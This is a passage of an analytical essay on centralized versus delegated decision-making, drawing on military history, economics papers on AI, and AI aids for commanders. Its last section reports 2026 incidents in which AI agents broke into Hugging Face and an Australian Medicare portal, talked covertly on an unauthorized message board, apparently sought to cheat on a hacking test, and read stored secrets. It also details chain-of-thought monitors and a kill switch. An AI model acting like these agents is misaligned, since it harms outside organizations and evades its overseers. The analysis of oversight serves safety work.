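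Galey would keep a short, explicit list of central decisions, limited to those involving extremely scarce assets, irreversible strategic consequences or a high risk of widening a war. Anyone who wanted to keep any other decision at the top would have to justify it. He warns that if planners call every target politically sensitive, all decisions will move up anyway. His list is close to the conditions above, though he gives less attention to whether the superior would have time to use his authority well.

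Galey takes the term "coupling" from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in places such as nuclear plants. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly affects the next and there is little slack, so a small fault can spread. Perrow thought that tight coupling called for central control and complexity called for local control, so he considered systems with both very dangerous. Galey's use of the theory is more one-sided. Two companies that need the same bridge still depend on each other, even if their captains are allowed to decide for themselves.

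Galey's best-known historical case is the Battle of Britain in 1940. Dowding's command linked radar stations and ground observers to a network of control rooms. According to Galey, information moved quickly through the network, while local sector stations decided when to launch fighters and where to send them.

Authority in the battle was less local than this suggests. Reports from the coastal radar stations went to a single filter room at Dowding's headquarters, and he resisted pressure to move the filtering down to the regional groups. The groups generally decided which squadrons would meet which raid. Sector stations guided the fighters by radio until the leader in the air saw the enemy and took over. Dowding moved squadrons between groups but stayed out of individual fights. This is better evidence for dividing decisions carefully among levels than for loosening control over all of them.

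The information was selective too. Control rooms plotted mainly the raids that concerned them, and pilots had no map. Much of the network ran over telephone lines on home soil, which the Germans could bomb but not jam from a distance. The battle is therefore little guide to how Galey's arrangement would survive modern electronic attack.

The battle also shows that commanders of equal rank can share information and still disagree. Keith Park, who commanded the group defending southeast England, wanted the neighboring group to protect his airfields while his own fighters were in the air. Its commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, favored large formations, which took longer to assemble. Park complained that they arrived late, while Leigh-Mallory's side blamed Park for calling them too late. Both groups were on the same network, but they needed a superior to settle the dispute, and Dowding let it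 go on too long.

Galey's other main case is Operation Overlord, the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. He says headquarters planned the air campaign centrally, and subordinate air commands then redirected fighter-bombers as the battle changed. This is broadly right for the later fighting. In late July, the American air commander Elwood Quesada put airmen with radios in the leading tanks to talk directly to the pilots overhead. On the day of the landings, however, requests for air support went through headquarters ships to a control center near London.

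The most important decisions stayed at the top throughout. Eisenhower chose the day of the invasion after hearing the weather forecast, and he had fought for authority over the heavy bombers. When those bombers opened the American breakout in late July, they killed more than 100 American soldiers, partly because the ground and air commanders had different understandings of the direction the bombers would come from. That failure supports Galey's demand for shared information, but it is little evidence about who should decide. The Allies also had thousands of aircraft and control of the air, so they could tolerate some of the waste that had worried Tedder in North Africa.

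Both of Galey's main cases ended in victory, and he doesn't compare them with campaigns that combined shared information and delegation but failed. He also cites the Vietnam War for its airborne controllers, who directed aircraft to new targets as they appeared. Gerber describes air command in the same war as a "decentralized quagmire," because the Air Force divided command among three levels and split the north into separate areas with the Navy. The two officers discuss different parts of the war, but Gerber's example shows the risk of considering only the arrangements that worked.

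Independently of these cases, Galey advises planners to write simpler plans with fewer steps that must happen in an exact order, because a commander is more likely to take control when a small delay could upset the whole plan. At the river, a division that gave each battalion its own crossing would have much less reason to control either one, but it would need a second set of bridging equipment and the engineers to install it.

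## Whether AI lifts the limit on what a leader can process

Two of the best reasons to delegate are that captains know things they can't easily put into a message and that a general can deal with only so many problems in an hour. If a machine could collect what captains know and work through it in seconds, armies might be able to centralize decisions they have had to leave to the people on the spot.

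Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the strongest case that AI could lift this limit, though they write about companies. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that nobody could plan an economy from the center, because the necessary knowledge was spread among millions of people and no planner could gather it all in time to use it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can store and copy. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now work much of this out from sales records. AI can also study records of experts' work to learn skills they can't explain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect AI to increase how much information one decision-maker can use. By 2025 a model could take in hundreds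 of pages at once and search much larger collections for relevant facts.

In a military equivalent, wheel-slip data from the captain's vehicles could show division how deep the mud is, and wristbands could show how little her drivers have slept. An army could also train software to flag villages with no laundry or animals, because the civilians have probably left. Colonel Wiercinski made that inference in Afghanistan while looking down from a helicopter.

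### When central ownership pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each decides how much effort to invest, for example in learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Nobody can write a contract for this effort, so people invest only as much as their share of the proceeds will repay. A manager who owns her café gets a larger share because she could still earn something without headquarters.

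The result depends on two numbers:

- λ, the coordination gain, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters controls both cafés than when it and the manager have only hers.
- α, local autonomy, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could get by running her café without headquarters.

Suppose a little more effort from the manager is worth v when she and headquarters run her café together. Part of her reward is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is λ × v / 6 if headquarters owns both, and v / 6 + α × v / 2 if each manager owns her own. (The fractions come from the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing proceeds according to what each party adds.) Central ownership gives her the larger reward when:

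λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds (Proposition 1). If α is 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6, meaning that joint control must make a manager's effort worth over 60 percent more. Central ownership can still be better at a lower λ if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

Proposition 2 covers the world Hayek described, in which managers can't hand over what they know, so a café is useless to headquarters without its manager. Owning both cafés gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, and a manager who doesn't own her café has less reason to learn about the neighborhood. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the potential gain from coordination. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, Proposition 1 applies again.

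A further result deals with limited attention. If there are N similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of K of them, central ownership is better when:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, central ownership is justified only if λ exceeds about 6.2 when headquarters can keep track of two cafés (K = 2), 2.5 when it can keep track of five, and 1.24 when it can keep track of all ten. AI that raised K from two to ten would therefore make central ownership much easier to justify.

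The model covers ownership and investment, not minute-by-minute command, so it leaves out waiting for an answer and acting on a wrong one. A captain also can't take her company elsewhere if talks with brigade break down, so she has no fallback like the café owner's. The two numbers still help in thinking about the river. A whole battalion crossing in sequence gains a great deal from joint direction, while a captain choosing between a ford and a farm bridge can get most of the value on her own.

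Some of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence long predates current AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' market share rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent. This shows that ownership has become more concentrated, but a large chain can still leave many decisions to its managers. Bloom and colleagues' factory study linked planning software to more autonomy for plant managers.

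Cookies are also an easy case, because customers don't disguise their tastes. Al-Qaeda fighters hid their camp on Takur Ghar, and an enemy who learned what the software was looking for could deceive it, for example by hanging out laundry.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect people on the spot to keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, during periods of turbulence, and when a decision can't wait for a signal to travel. They think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy, but these cases are common in war.

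### Knowledge can also move down

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Goldfarb points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. A café franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI makes the head office's knowledge easy to copy, a café owner can forecast demand and manage her stock without the franchise.

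Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility. They still expect central control to be more attractive where local decisions depend heavily on each other.

Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do work that used to need a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. He also expects access to spread widely, as it did with personal computers and the internet. He notes that 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. His argument would be much weaker if only a few large organizations could afford the best systems.

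Both papers mention Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take it as a sign of centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally mean radical decentralization. One person would decide everything in such a company, but an economy with thousands of these companies would have many more independent decision-makers. An army is a single organization, so a general who ran a division with AI and no staff would be centralizing command.

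Goldfarb's point about headquarters' knowledge applies well to armies, although his independent café owner has no military counterpart. A program on the captain's tablet could contain what division's engineers know about bridges and enough of the division's plan for her to see whether the battalion needs this crossing or just any crossing by noon. She would then have less reason to call.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) finds that AI's effect depends on how capable it is and whether it can work alone. The paper adds AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge, to Garicano's theory of workers and the more knowledgeable people who help them, called solvers.

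If AI agents know about as much as an ordinary worker, they take over routine work, and some human workers become solvers. If the agents know as much as a solver, they take over much of the advising, and some human solvers go back to routine work.

AI may raise or lower the number of subordinates a leader can handle. In one of Ide and Talamàs's numerical examples, each request for help takes a solver half as long as a worker spends on a job. Before AI, the best solver supervises workers who can solve about 76 percent of their problems, and by the model's formula she can supervise about 8.5 of them. AI agents that can solve only 42.5 percent are cheap enough for her to switch to, but they need help so often that she can supervise only about 3.5. With agents that can solve 85 percent, she can supervise about 13. A general with a large staff of mediocre AI agents could therefore be busier than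 before.

Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, perhaps because the law forbids it to do more. If its advice is useful, the least knowledgeable people consult it instead of another person. Total output is lower than if the AI could also work alone, but these people benefit more. A lieutenant with such an adviser on a tablet would take fewer questions to the colonel.

The theory is about jobs and wages, though, and in it a solver who doesn't know the answer only fails to help. A real AI system may also give a wrong answer that the lieutenant believes.

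### AI on the staff

Military writers disagree about who should benefit from this processing. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a U.S. Army War College article, Matei and Reed (2025) want a lot of detail to go up and concise guidance to come down. Software would first organize video, reports and other data by linking related items, which they call condensation. It would then pick out what a particular commander needs, which they call distillation. Instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander might get one message reporting the loss of the main supply route and recommending another route.

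Matei and Reed describe a French design that works in a similar way. The commander chooses three to five critical questions. Simple rules raise an alert for events such as a sensor detecting damage to a bridge. People and software work together on harder questions, such as whether the enemy is preparing to attack. The staff review the evidence and adjust the thresholds for future alerts.

This could help Major Culbreth's overloaded captain. Matei and Reed also warn that better visibility may tempt senior leaders to hover over every tactical decision. But they would give headquarters the full depth of information and tactical teams only what they need, which could strengthen that temptation. In the earlier live-feed example, subordinates referred more problems to the leader when knowledge became easier to get only for the leader. A simple improvement would be to let the captain open the reports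 behind any summary she receives.

Matei and Reed make a proposal but do not test it. They cite a simulation by West Point cadets in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. To judge future systems, they suggest measuring how much data arrives, how quickly software processes it, how quickly commanders act, and how often they adopt the recommendations. These measures would not show whether a decision was right, since a commander who instantly approved every recommendation would score very well on the last two.

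Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, put more emphasis on junior leaders. They imagine an infantry company commander in 2028 whose software suggests where to fight and whose platoon leaders refine the suggestions. A soldier could give a swarm of drones a purpose, limits and preferences, much as a colonel gives a captain his intent. The software could then estimate the chance of success. Jensen and Kwon think this will work only if soldiers and software share enough context. They want the Army to teach every soldier how such systems use data, and to record how leaders decide in exercises so the software can learn from their decisions.

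Those records could move decisions upward, a possibility Jensen and Kwon don't discuss. A database of captains' decisions is the kind of local knowledge that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect headquarters to acquire. The Army might collect it to help captains and later use it in a program at division that makes decisions for them.

Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon's reliance on closed frontier models, the most capable commercial systems, pushes it toward centralization. These models usually run in distant data centers, so an enemy can cut the connection. A contract dispute can also remove a model before any fighting starts, and Nichols cites a 2026 order for federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. He wants units to have smaller models on computers they control.

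Cody Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, bases his evidence on dozens of AI agents that he runs in his basement to buy underpriced computer hardware. He admits that this doesn't translate to combat.

Nichols's argument about broken links is sound, but where a model runs doesn't determine who decides. While the connection lasts, a captain can use a distant model to make her own decisions, and a general can use one in his own headquarters to direct her. The location matters most when the connection fails, because a captain who depends on a distant model then loses access to it at the same time as she loses contact with her colonel.

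*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that AI can support either central control or local initiative, depending largely on an army's command culture. It suggests that Western armies may be well placed to use AI to empower subordinates because of their long tradition of delegation. That seems optimistic, since American generals had the same tradition when they were positioning squads by radio. The commander's habits may matter as much as the army's culture, as Ukraine's change of commander-in-chief suggests.

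### How much time a summary saves

The leader in the earlier queue needed an average of ten minutes for each problem. Suppose he spent six of those minutes reading and four thinking, and AI summaries cut the reading to one minute. He could then settle 12 problems an hour instead of six. If 5.7 problems arrived per hour, the average wait would fall from 200 minutes to about ten.

This assumes he trusts the summaries. If he checks one against the original reports, he spends the six minutes anyway.

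| Summaries he checks | Problems he can settle per hour | Average wait when 5.7 arrive per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 minutes |
| One in five | 9.7 | 15 minutes |
| Half | 7.5 | 33 minutes |
| All | 5.5 | Keeps growing |

If the leader checked everything, he would be slower than he was without AI. Even if reading took no time, four minutes of thinking per problem would limit him to 15 problems an hour. To handle more, he would have to let the software do some of the thinking.

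Faster answers would probably also bring him more questions. If the number reaching him doubled to 11.4 an hour, people would wait an average of 100 minutes even if he checked nothing. AI can add to a leader's workload in other ways too. Matei and Reed repeat a public claim that the Maven Smart System, an American targeting program, has cut the time to process satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. If a general still has to approve each strike, his staff can now send him recommendations far faster than he can consider them.

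Checking is worth some of this time because a summary can be wrong in ways its reader can't see. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten AI models wrote of scientific texts. The models often turned a limited finding about particular patients into a general claim. Three of them did this in 26 to 73 percent of cases. The odds of such a claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in human ones. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

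An AI summary could similarly turn a scout's report that she saw nobody near the bridge at 2 a.m. into "no enemy at the bridge". Newer models may make this mistake less often, and a scout's report is much simpler than a medical paper, so the percentages probably don't apply here. But any summary leaves something out, and qualifications such as the time of an observation are easy to lose.

### Approving what the machine recommends

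A leader who runs short of time may start approving recommendations without examining them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, even when there are signs it is wrong.

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a possible case from a war game at the Army War College in July 2025. The organizers at first discouraged a team of officers from using AI. As soon as the team had permission, it asked for a plan from Donovan, a system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players realized this about 30 minutes into the game, but one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

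In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. The example is too weak to support that conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan too, the scenario didn't mention it, and tension over Taiwan has precedents. The students settled on a much less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended, so they were evidently willing to disagree with it.

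Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how many people took part or how a team without AI performed, and they call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. A better model would probably have noticed the missing resources, but it might also give officers less reason to look for its remaining mistakes.

Those mistakes can be hard to predict. Nichols notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, when tested, succeeded all six times at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who has watched a system solve a hard problem may therefore have little idea which easy problem it will get wrong.

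A small medical trial provides better evidence about wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had been trained to use AI and evaluate its output, and all could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for those with correct advice. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. Still, the training did not fully protect the doctors.

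Approving every recommendation can be sensible. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, while the leader alone would be right in 80. If he reviews its recommendations, corrects half of its ten errors and wrongly overrules one in 20 of its correct answers, he fixes five decisions and spoils four or five. He would do about as well by approving them all unread.

In that case he still has formal authority, but the people who chose the system's data, thresholds and instructions have the real authority, as the drone crew had much of it in Uruzgan.

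### The same program for the captain

The same AI system could lead to any of three outcomes. A leader might make more decisions and make them well, he might approve the system's recommendations without adding anything, or his captains might use the system to make better decisions themselves and ask him less often. All three could look like success if the army measured only speed.

If the colonel is only going to approve what the program recommends, the captain might as well approve it herself. If both follow the same program with the same data, they are equally likely to be right, so waiting for him only loses time. But the colonel's version may have better data about other units or the government's aims, which would be a good reason to ask him, though it might be even better to send her those data.

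Under the earlier test for moving a decision up, the program's effect depends on who gets it. If it raises only the colonel's chance of choosing correctly at the river, from 80 to 90 percent, it is worth waiting up to five hours for his answer instead of two and a half. If it raises only the captain's, from 70 to 80 percent, she gains nothing by asking him, because his chance is also 80 percent.

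Ten captains using their own judgment will tend to make different mistakes, but if they all follow one program that overrates farm bridges, they may all make the same mistake on the same night. Nichols raises a similar concern about AI agents that share one underlying model. Delegating decisions to the captains would then do little to limit the damage, although a captain standing beside the bridge might notice a problem that a colonel reading a recommendation would miss.

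An exercise could show how a particular AI system affects a headquarters. The organizers would plant errors in some recommendations, such as a bridge rated for twice the load it can carry, and have leaders and captains write down their own choices before seeing the system's recommendations. A leader who is really deciding should catch many of the errors, while one who only approves should catch almost none. The written choices would also show whether the captains did better with the system than without it. Wilcox and Metcalf already want officers to see models fail during their training and to think about a problem before asking AI.

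An exercise with planted errors would probably make officers look more careful than they are. If every tenth recommendation is wrong, they will soon start checking. If the real system is wrong once in a thousand times, they may have stopped checking long before an error appears.

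## Who decides when monitoring flags an AI emergency

AI developers now watch their systems somewhat as a headquarters watches its troops. Many of these systems are agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps, and a developer may run thousands at once. In an AI emergency, an AI system is causing serious harm or may soon do so, and someone must decide quickly whether to stop or restrict it. That person could be an engineer on call, a chief executive or a government minister. Software might also stop the system before any of them hears about it.

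OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had two such incidents in the summer of 2026. In one, its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American technology company, and in the other, an agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI, outside investigators and the Australian government have since released enough detail to piece together much of who knew about each incident and when.

### Alerts and stop authority at OpenAI

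In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI describes what it monitored before the attack and what it has changed. A cybersecurity tool raised alerts about unusual activity on the company's research computers. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. But it used these mainly on agents that help its staff write code, and less during training and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

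OpenAI now wants these monitors to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. The people paged are fairly junior, but they may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

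In August OpenAI had not finished assigning the other decisions, but said it would clarify who may isolate systems, notify other organizations and approve a restart. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management, oversees safety.

In November the company added a faster way to stop a research model. The system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number, and that the software running the model checks whether the job is still authorized before producing any output. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. Any research job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case, a written argument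 that the job is safe enough to run, so someone has to make part of the decision before the job starts.

Either a researcher or a monitoring system can trigger a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The 35 seconds begin only after that decision. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent tests of the kill switch's speed, or figures on how often it has been used and how many stops were false alarms.

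### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into its systems, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat.

| Date (UTC) | Who knew | Who could act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team could have raised an alarm | OpenAI reports no stop |
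| June 27 | On-call responders, after a security alert | The responders and whoever ran the test | The responders advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders, after a shared service failed | The responders | They took the service offline that day |
| July 7 | Responders knew agents had taken control of the service | Whoever approved restarts | The tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face found an intruder, but OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible | Hugging Face could shut the agents out, and OpenAI could have stopped them | Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 |
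| July 19 | OpenAI's responders, after an alert at 12:03 | The responders | They began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack | Both companies | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in. The responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They were close to the problem and knew a good deal about it, but judged that the test could continue. This suggests that the people nearest to events don't always decide well.

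Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The two failures occurred at different levels. Some staff saw the signs but did too little, while OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI launched new agents in July. Stopping it would have helped much more if someone had also told those leaders why the test had to stop.

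The responders were quicker on July 5, when they found the service compromised and took it offline. Two days later OpenAI approved a restart, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an American organization that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with help from another group, Redwood Research. Neither METR nor OpenAI identifies who gave the approval. By July 8 new agents were exchanging messages again.

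Most of the agents on the message board stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, in the middle of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. If an engineer or an automatic process ended them for a routine reason, that may have cut the attack short without anyone at OpenAI knowing about it.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. For several days, Hugging Face didn't know the source of the attack, and OpenAI hadn't connected the attack with its own records, which would have identified the source.

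The alert that finally led to a stop came on July 19. OpenAI's responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin shutting down the test, and during that time agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on OpenAI's systems. Control Room would have shortened this delay only a little, because most of it came before the decision to stop. Under the 30-minute rule, the shutdown could have begun about five hours earlier, before the agents reached those secrets. But the rule applies to the most severe alerts, and it isn't clear that OpenAI would have classified this one that way at 12:03.

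OpenAI judges with hindsight that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert did reach its responders on June 27, and they let the test run. The new rule that responders must pause when unsure may therefore matter more than the new monitors.

OpenAI made larger decisions after the first stop. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. It found and shut down one more copy from the family on July 29. By then, teams from across the company were reporting regularly to executives, and outside lawyers were involved. The responders had made the first stop themselves, and OpenAI doesn't report that they waited for an executive's approval.

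### Reading 70,000 messages

METR counted about 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files on the message board between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,170 hours, so OpenAI would have needed about ten people reading day and night to keep up. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, enough to take nearly 20 hours to read. Messages arrived at an average of nearly 600 an hour, about a hundred times the six problems an hour that the leader in the earlier queue example could settle.

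A minute is probably too short. About 6,000 of the items were files, and METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Each agent also left a record of its work, often many millions of words or parts of words long.

OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from each other, so a single message was enough to show that something had gone wrong, and nobody had to read 70,000 of them to decide whether to stop the test. An engineer could have checked in a minute whether the agents were supposed to be talking at all. Finding out what they were planning and how serious it was, as an executive might have wanted to do first, would have taken many hours of reading.

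METR's investigation shows how long it can take to understand such an incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. In one case, an agent described another agent's conduct without making clear that the conduct was malicious and deceptive.

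METR did most of this analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but couldn't rule it out. An executive who relied on AI summaries during such an emergency would face an extra risk, because the model writing the summaries might have the same faults as the agents it described.

Searching old records takes even more work. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 million gigabytes of data for similar incidents, and had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents.

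### The Medicare portal

In one incident that OpenAI found in this review, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. This happened on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* bases its timeline on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

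Nobody seems to have known about the break-in for about 54 days. OpenAI could have stopped the agent in June if someone had been watching. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs.

OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell anyone in Australia. The agent's task had presumably ended long before, so the urgent decision was whether to take the vulnerable portal offline. Only Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal, could do that, and it didn't know there was a problem.

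Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. Information Age reports that he also said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Both explanations may be true, but Services Australia could have checked its own portal in August without all the facts OpenAI wanted.

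OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. The agency's security team found the email in a daily check about 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. On Monday the team began testing whether the problem was real, and it confirmed the problem on Tuesday, September 15. Agency executives discussed the consequences of closing the portal, and it went offline at 6 p.m. that day.

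The minister responsible for the agency heard through her office on September 17, and the prime minister's office heard two days later. The portal was already offline by then, though the delays may have been politically awkward. Of the 88 days between the break-in and the shutdown, 83 passed before OpenAI sent its email. Asking the prime minister to approve the shutdown would only have delayed it further.

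Publicity soon drew more attention from the minister's office. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six other cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how it would investigate and disclose cases of models behaving in unintended ways. Two days later, a member of the minister's staff asked the agency whether OpenAI was going to announce the Medicare incident too. On September 19, another of the minister's representatives suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The general who watched a compound from a distance had also worried about having to answer for it later, but here the worry led officials to pass information up after the agency had made the main technical decision.

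The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organizations immediately, even if it has only partial information. Kwon said the company had told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is only one case, from a time when the company was under intense scrutiny.

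### The pull toward the top

Executives have legal and political reasons to want a say when an alert comes in. An AI company may be legally liable for what its agents do. Fortune (2026) reports that European Union law requires developers of AI models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two. No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but members of Congress had been asking about them. Someone senior will have to answer these questions and will probably want to know about an alert before regulators and journalists do.

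Government contacts add to the pressure. A minister who is worried about an AI agent will probably call the chief executive rather than the engineer on duty. The chief executive, having promised the minister that the company is handling it, then has a personal reason to check what the engineer is doing. Control Room makes it easier for the chief executive to intervene, because stopping work across the company no longer depends on each research team's own software.

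In the two incidents, too little information reached the top and senior people intervened too late. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because nobody at the top was watching a live feed of these agents. The delays show what can happen when leaders can't see a problem, but not what the same leaders would do with a dashboard. They are a good reason to send leaders alerts, but not to make responders wait for a leader's permission.

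Automatic stops are a stronger objection. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model monitors every frontier model during training and can trigger Control Room to stop it. The stop takes 35 seconds, which is too fast for an executive to intervene. The people who set the monitor's threshold made much of the decision beforehand, perhaps months earlier. If executives approve that threshold, authority has still moved upward, without slowing the response.

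Thresholds also determine the number of false alarms. Suppose OpenAI runs its agents a billion times over ten months, and a monitor wrongly raises a serious alert once in every 100,000 runs. Reviewing the resulting 10,000 false alerts for 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or more than 16 hours a day, which a team working in shifts could handle but a single executive could not. Researchers would also get tired of losing work to false alarms and ask for a higher threshold, and whoever granted the request would have a lot of real authority over the next emergency.

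The Insider reports that in September a monitor caught a model in training contacting an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. Executives presumably ordered a pause that large, but The Insider doesn't report who made the decision or whether someone lower down had already stopped the individual run. If a responder did stop the run first, the urgent decision was made at a lower level and only the broader one went to executives.

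### Stopping first and restarting later

The case for letting a junior person stop a run depends on what a needless pause costs. Suppose a real break-in does 10 units of harm for each hour it continues, and a needless pause wastes 1 unit an hour. An engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an alert is real, and she needs two hours to reach an executive. If she lets the agents run in the meantime, the expected harm is 4 units. If she pauses them, the expected waste is 1.6 units. With p as the chance that the alert is real, she should pause while she waits if:

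p × 10 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true whenever p is above about 9 percent. The length of the wait doesn't matter, because a longer wait raises both costs equally. So even if the executive would make a much better decision than the engineer, the engineer should stop the agents first and then ask. OpenAI has a rule with much the same effect, which requires responders to pause unless they can show an alert is false. This rule is the reverse of the Navy's command by negation, in which a subordinate keeps going unless a superior objects.

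The balance changes for a product that customers already use, because a hospital or a business may depend on it and a sudden stop could itself do harm. If stopping it wasted 20 units an hour, the engineer should wait until she was about 67 percent sure. She might be able to suspend one account or turn off internet access first. A more senior duty officer should probably decide whether to shut down a public product completely, provided someone with that authority is always available within minutes.

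Halting the agents also may not undo what they have done. CIOL notes that Control Room stops further model output but may leave the underlying research process running. Passwords that agents have already copied to another company's server would stay there. So responders may have to warn other organizations soon after they stop the run, before anyone fully understands what happened.

People at a fairly low level should also be able to send warnings. In the Medicare case, a mistaken early warning would have taken the agency a few hours to check. An engineer could contact the other organization's security team directly while a manager made sure that the government had received the message. If every warning has to go through executives and lawyers first, it may be slow to reach the people who can fix the security hole.

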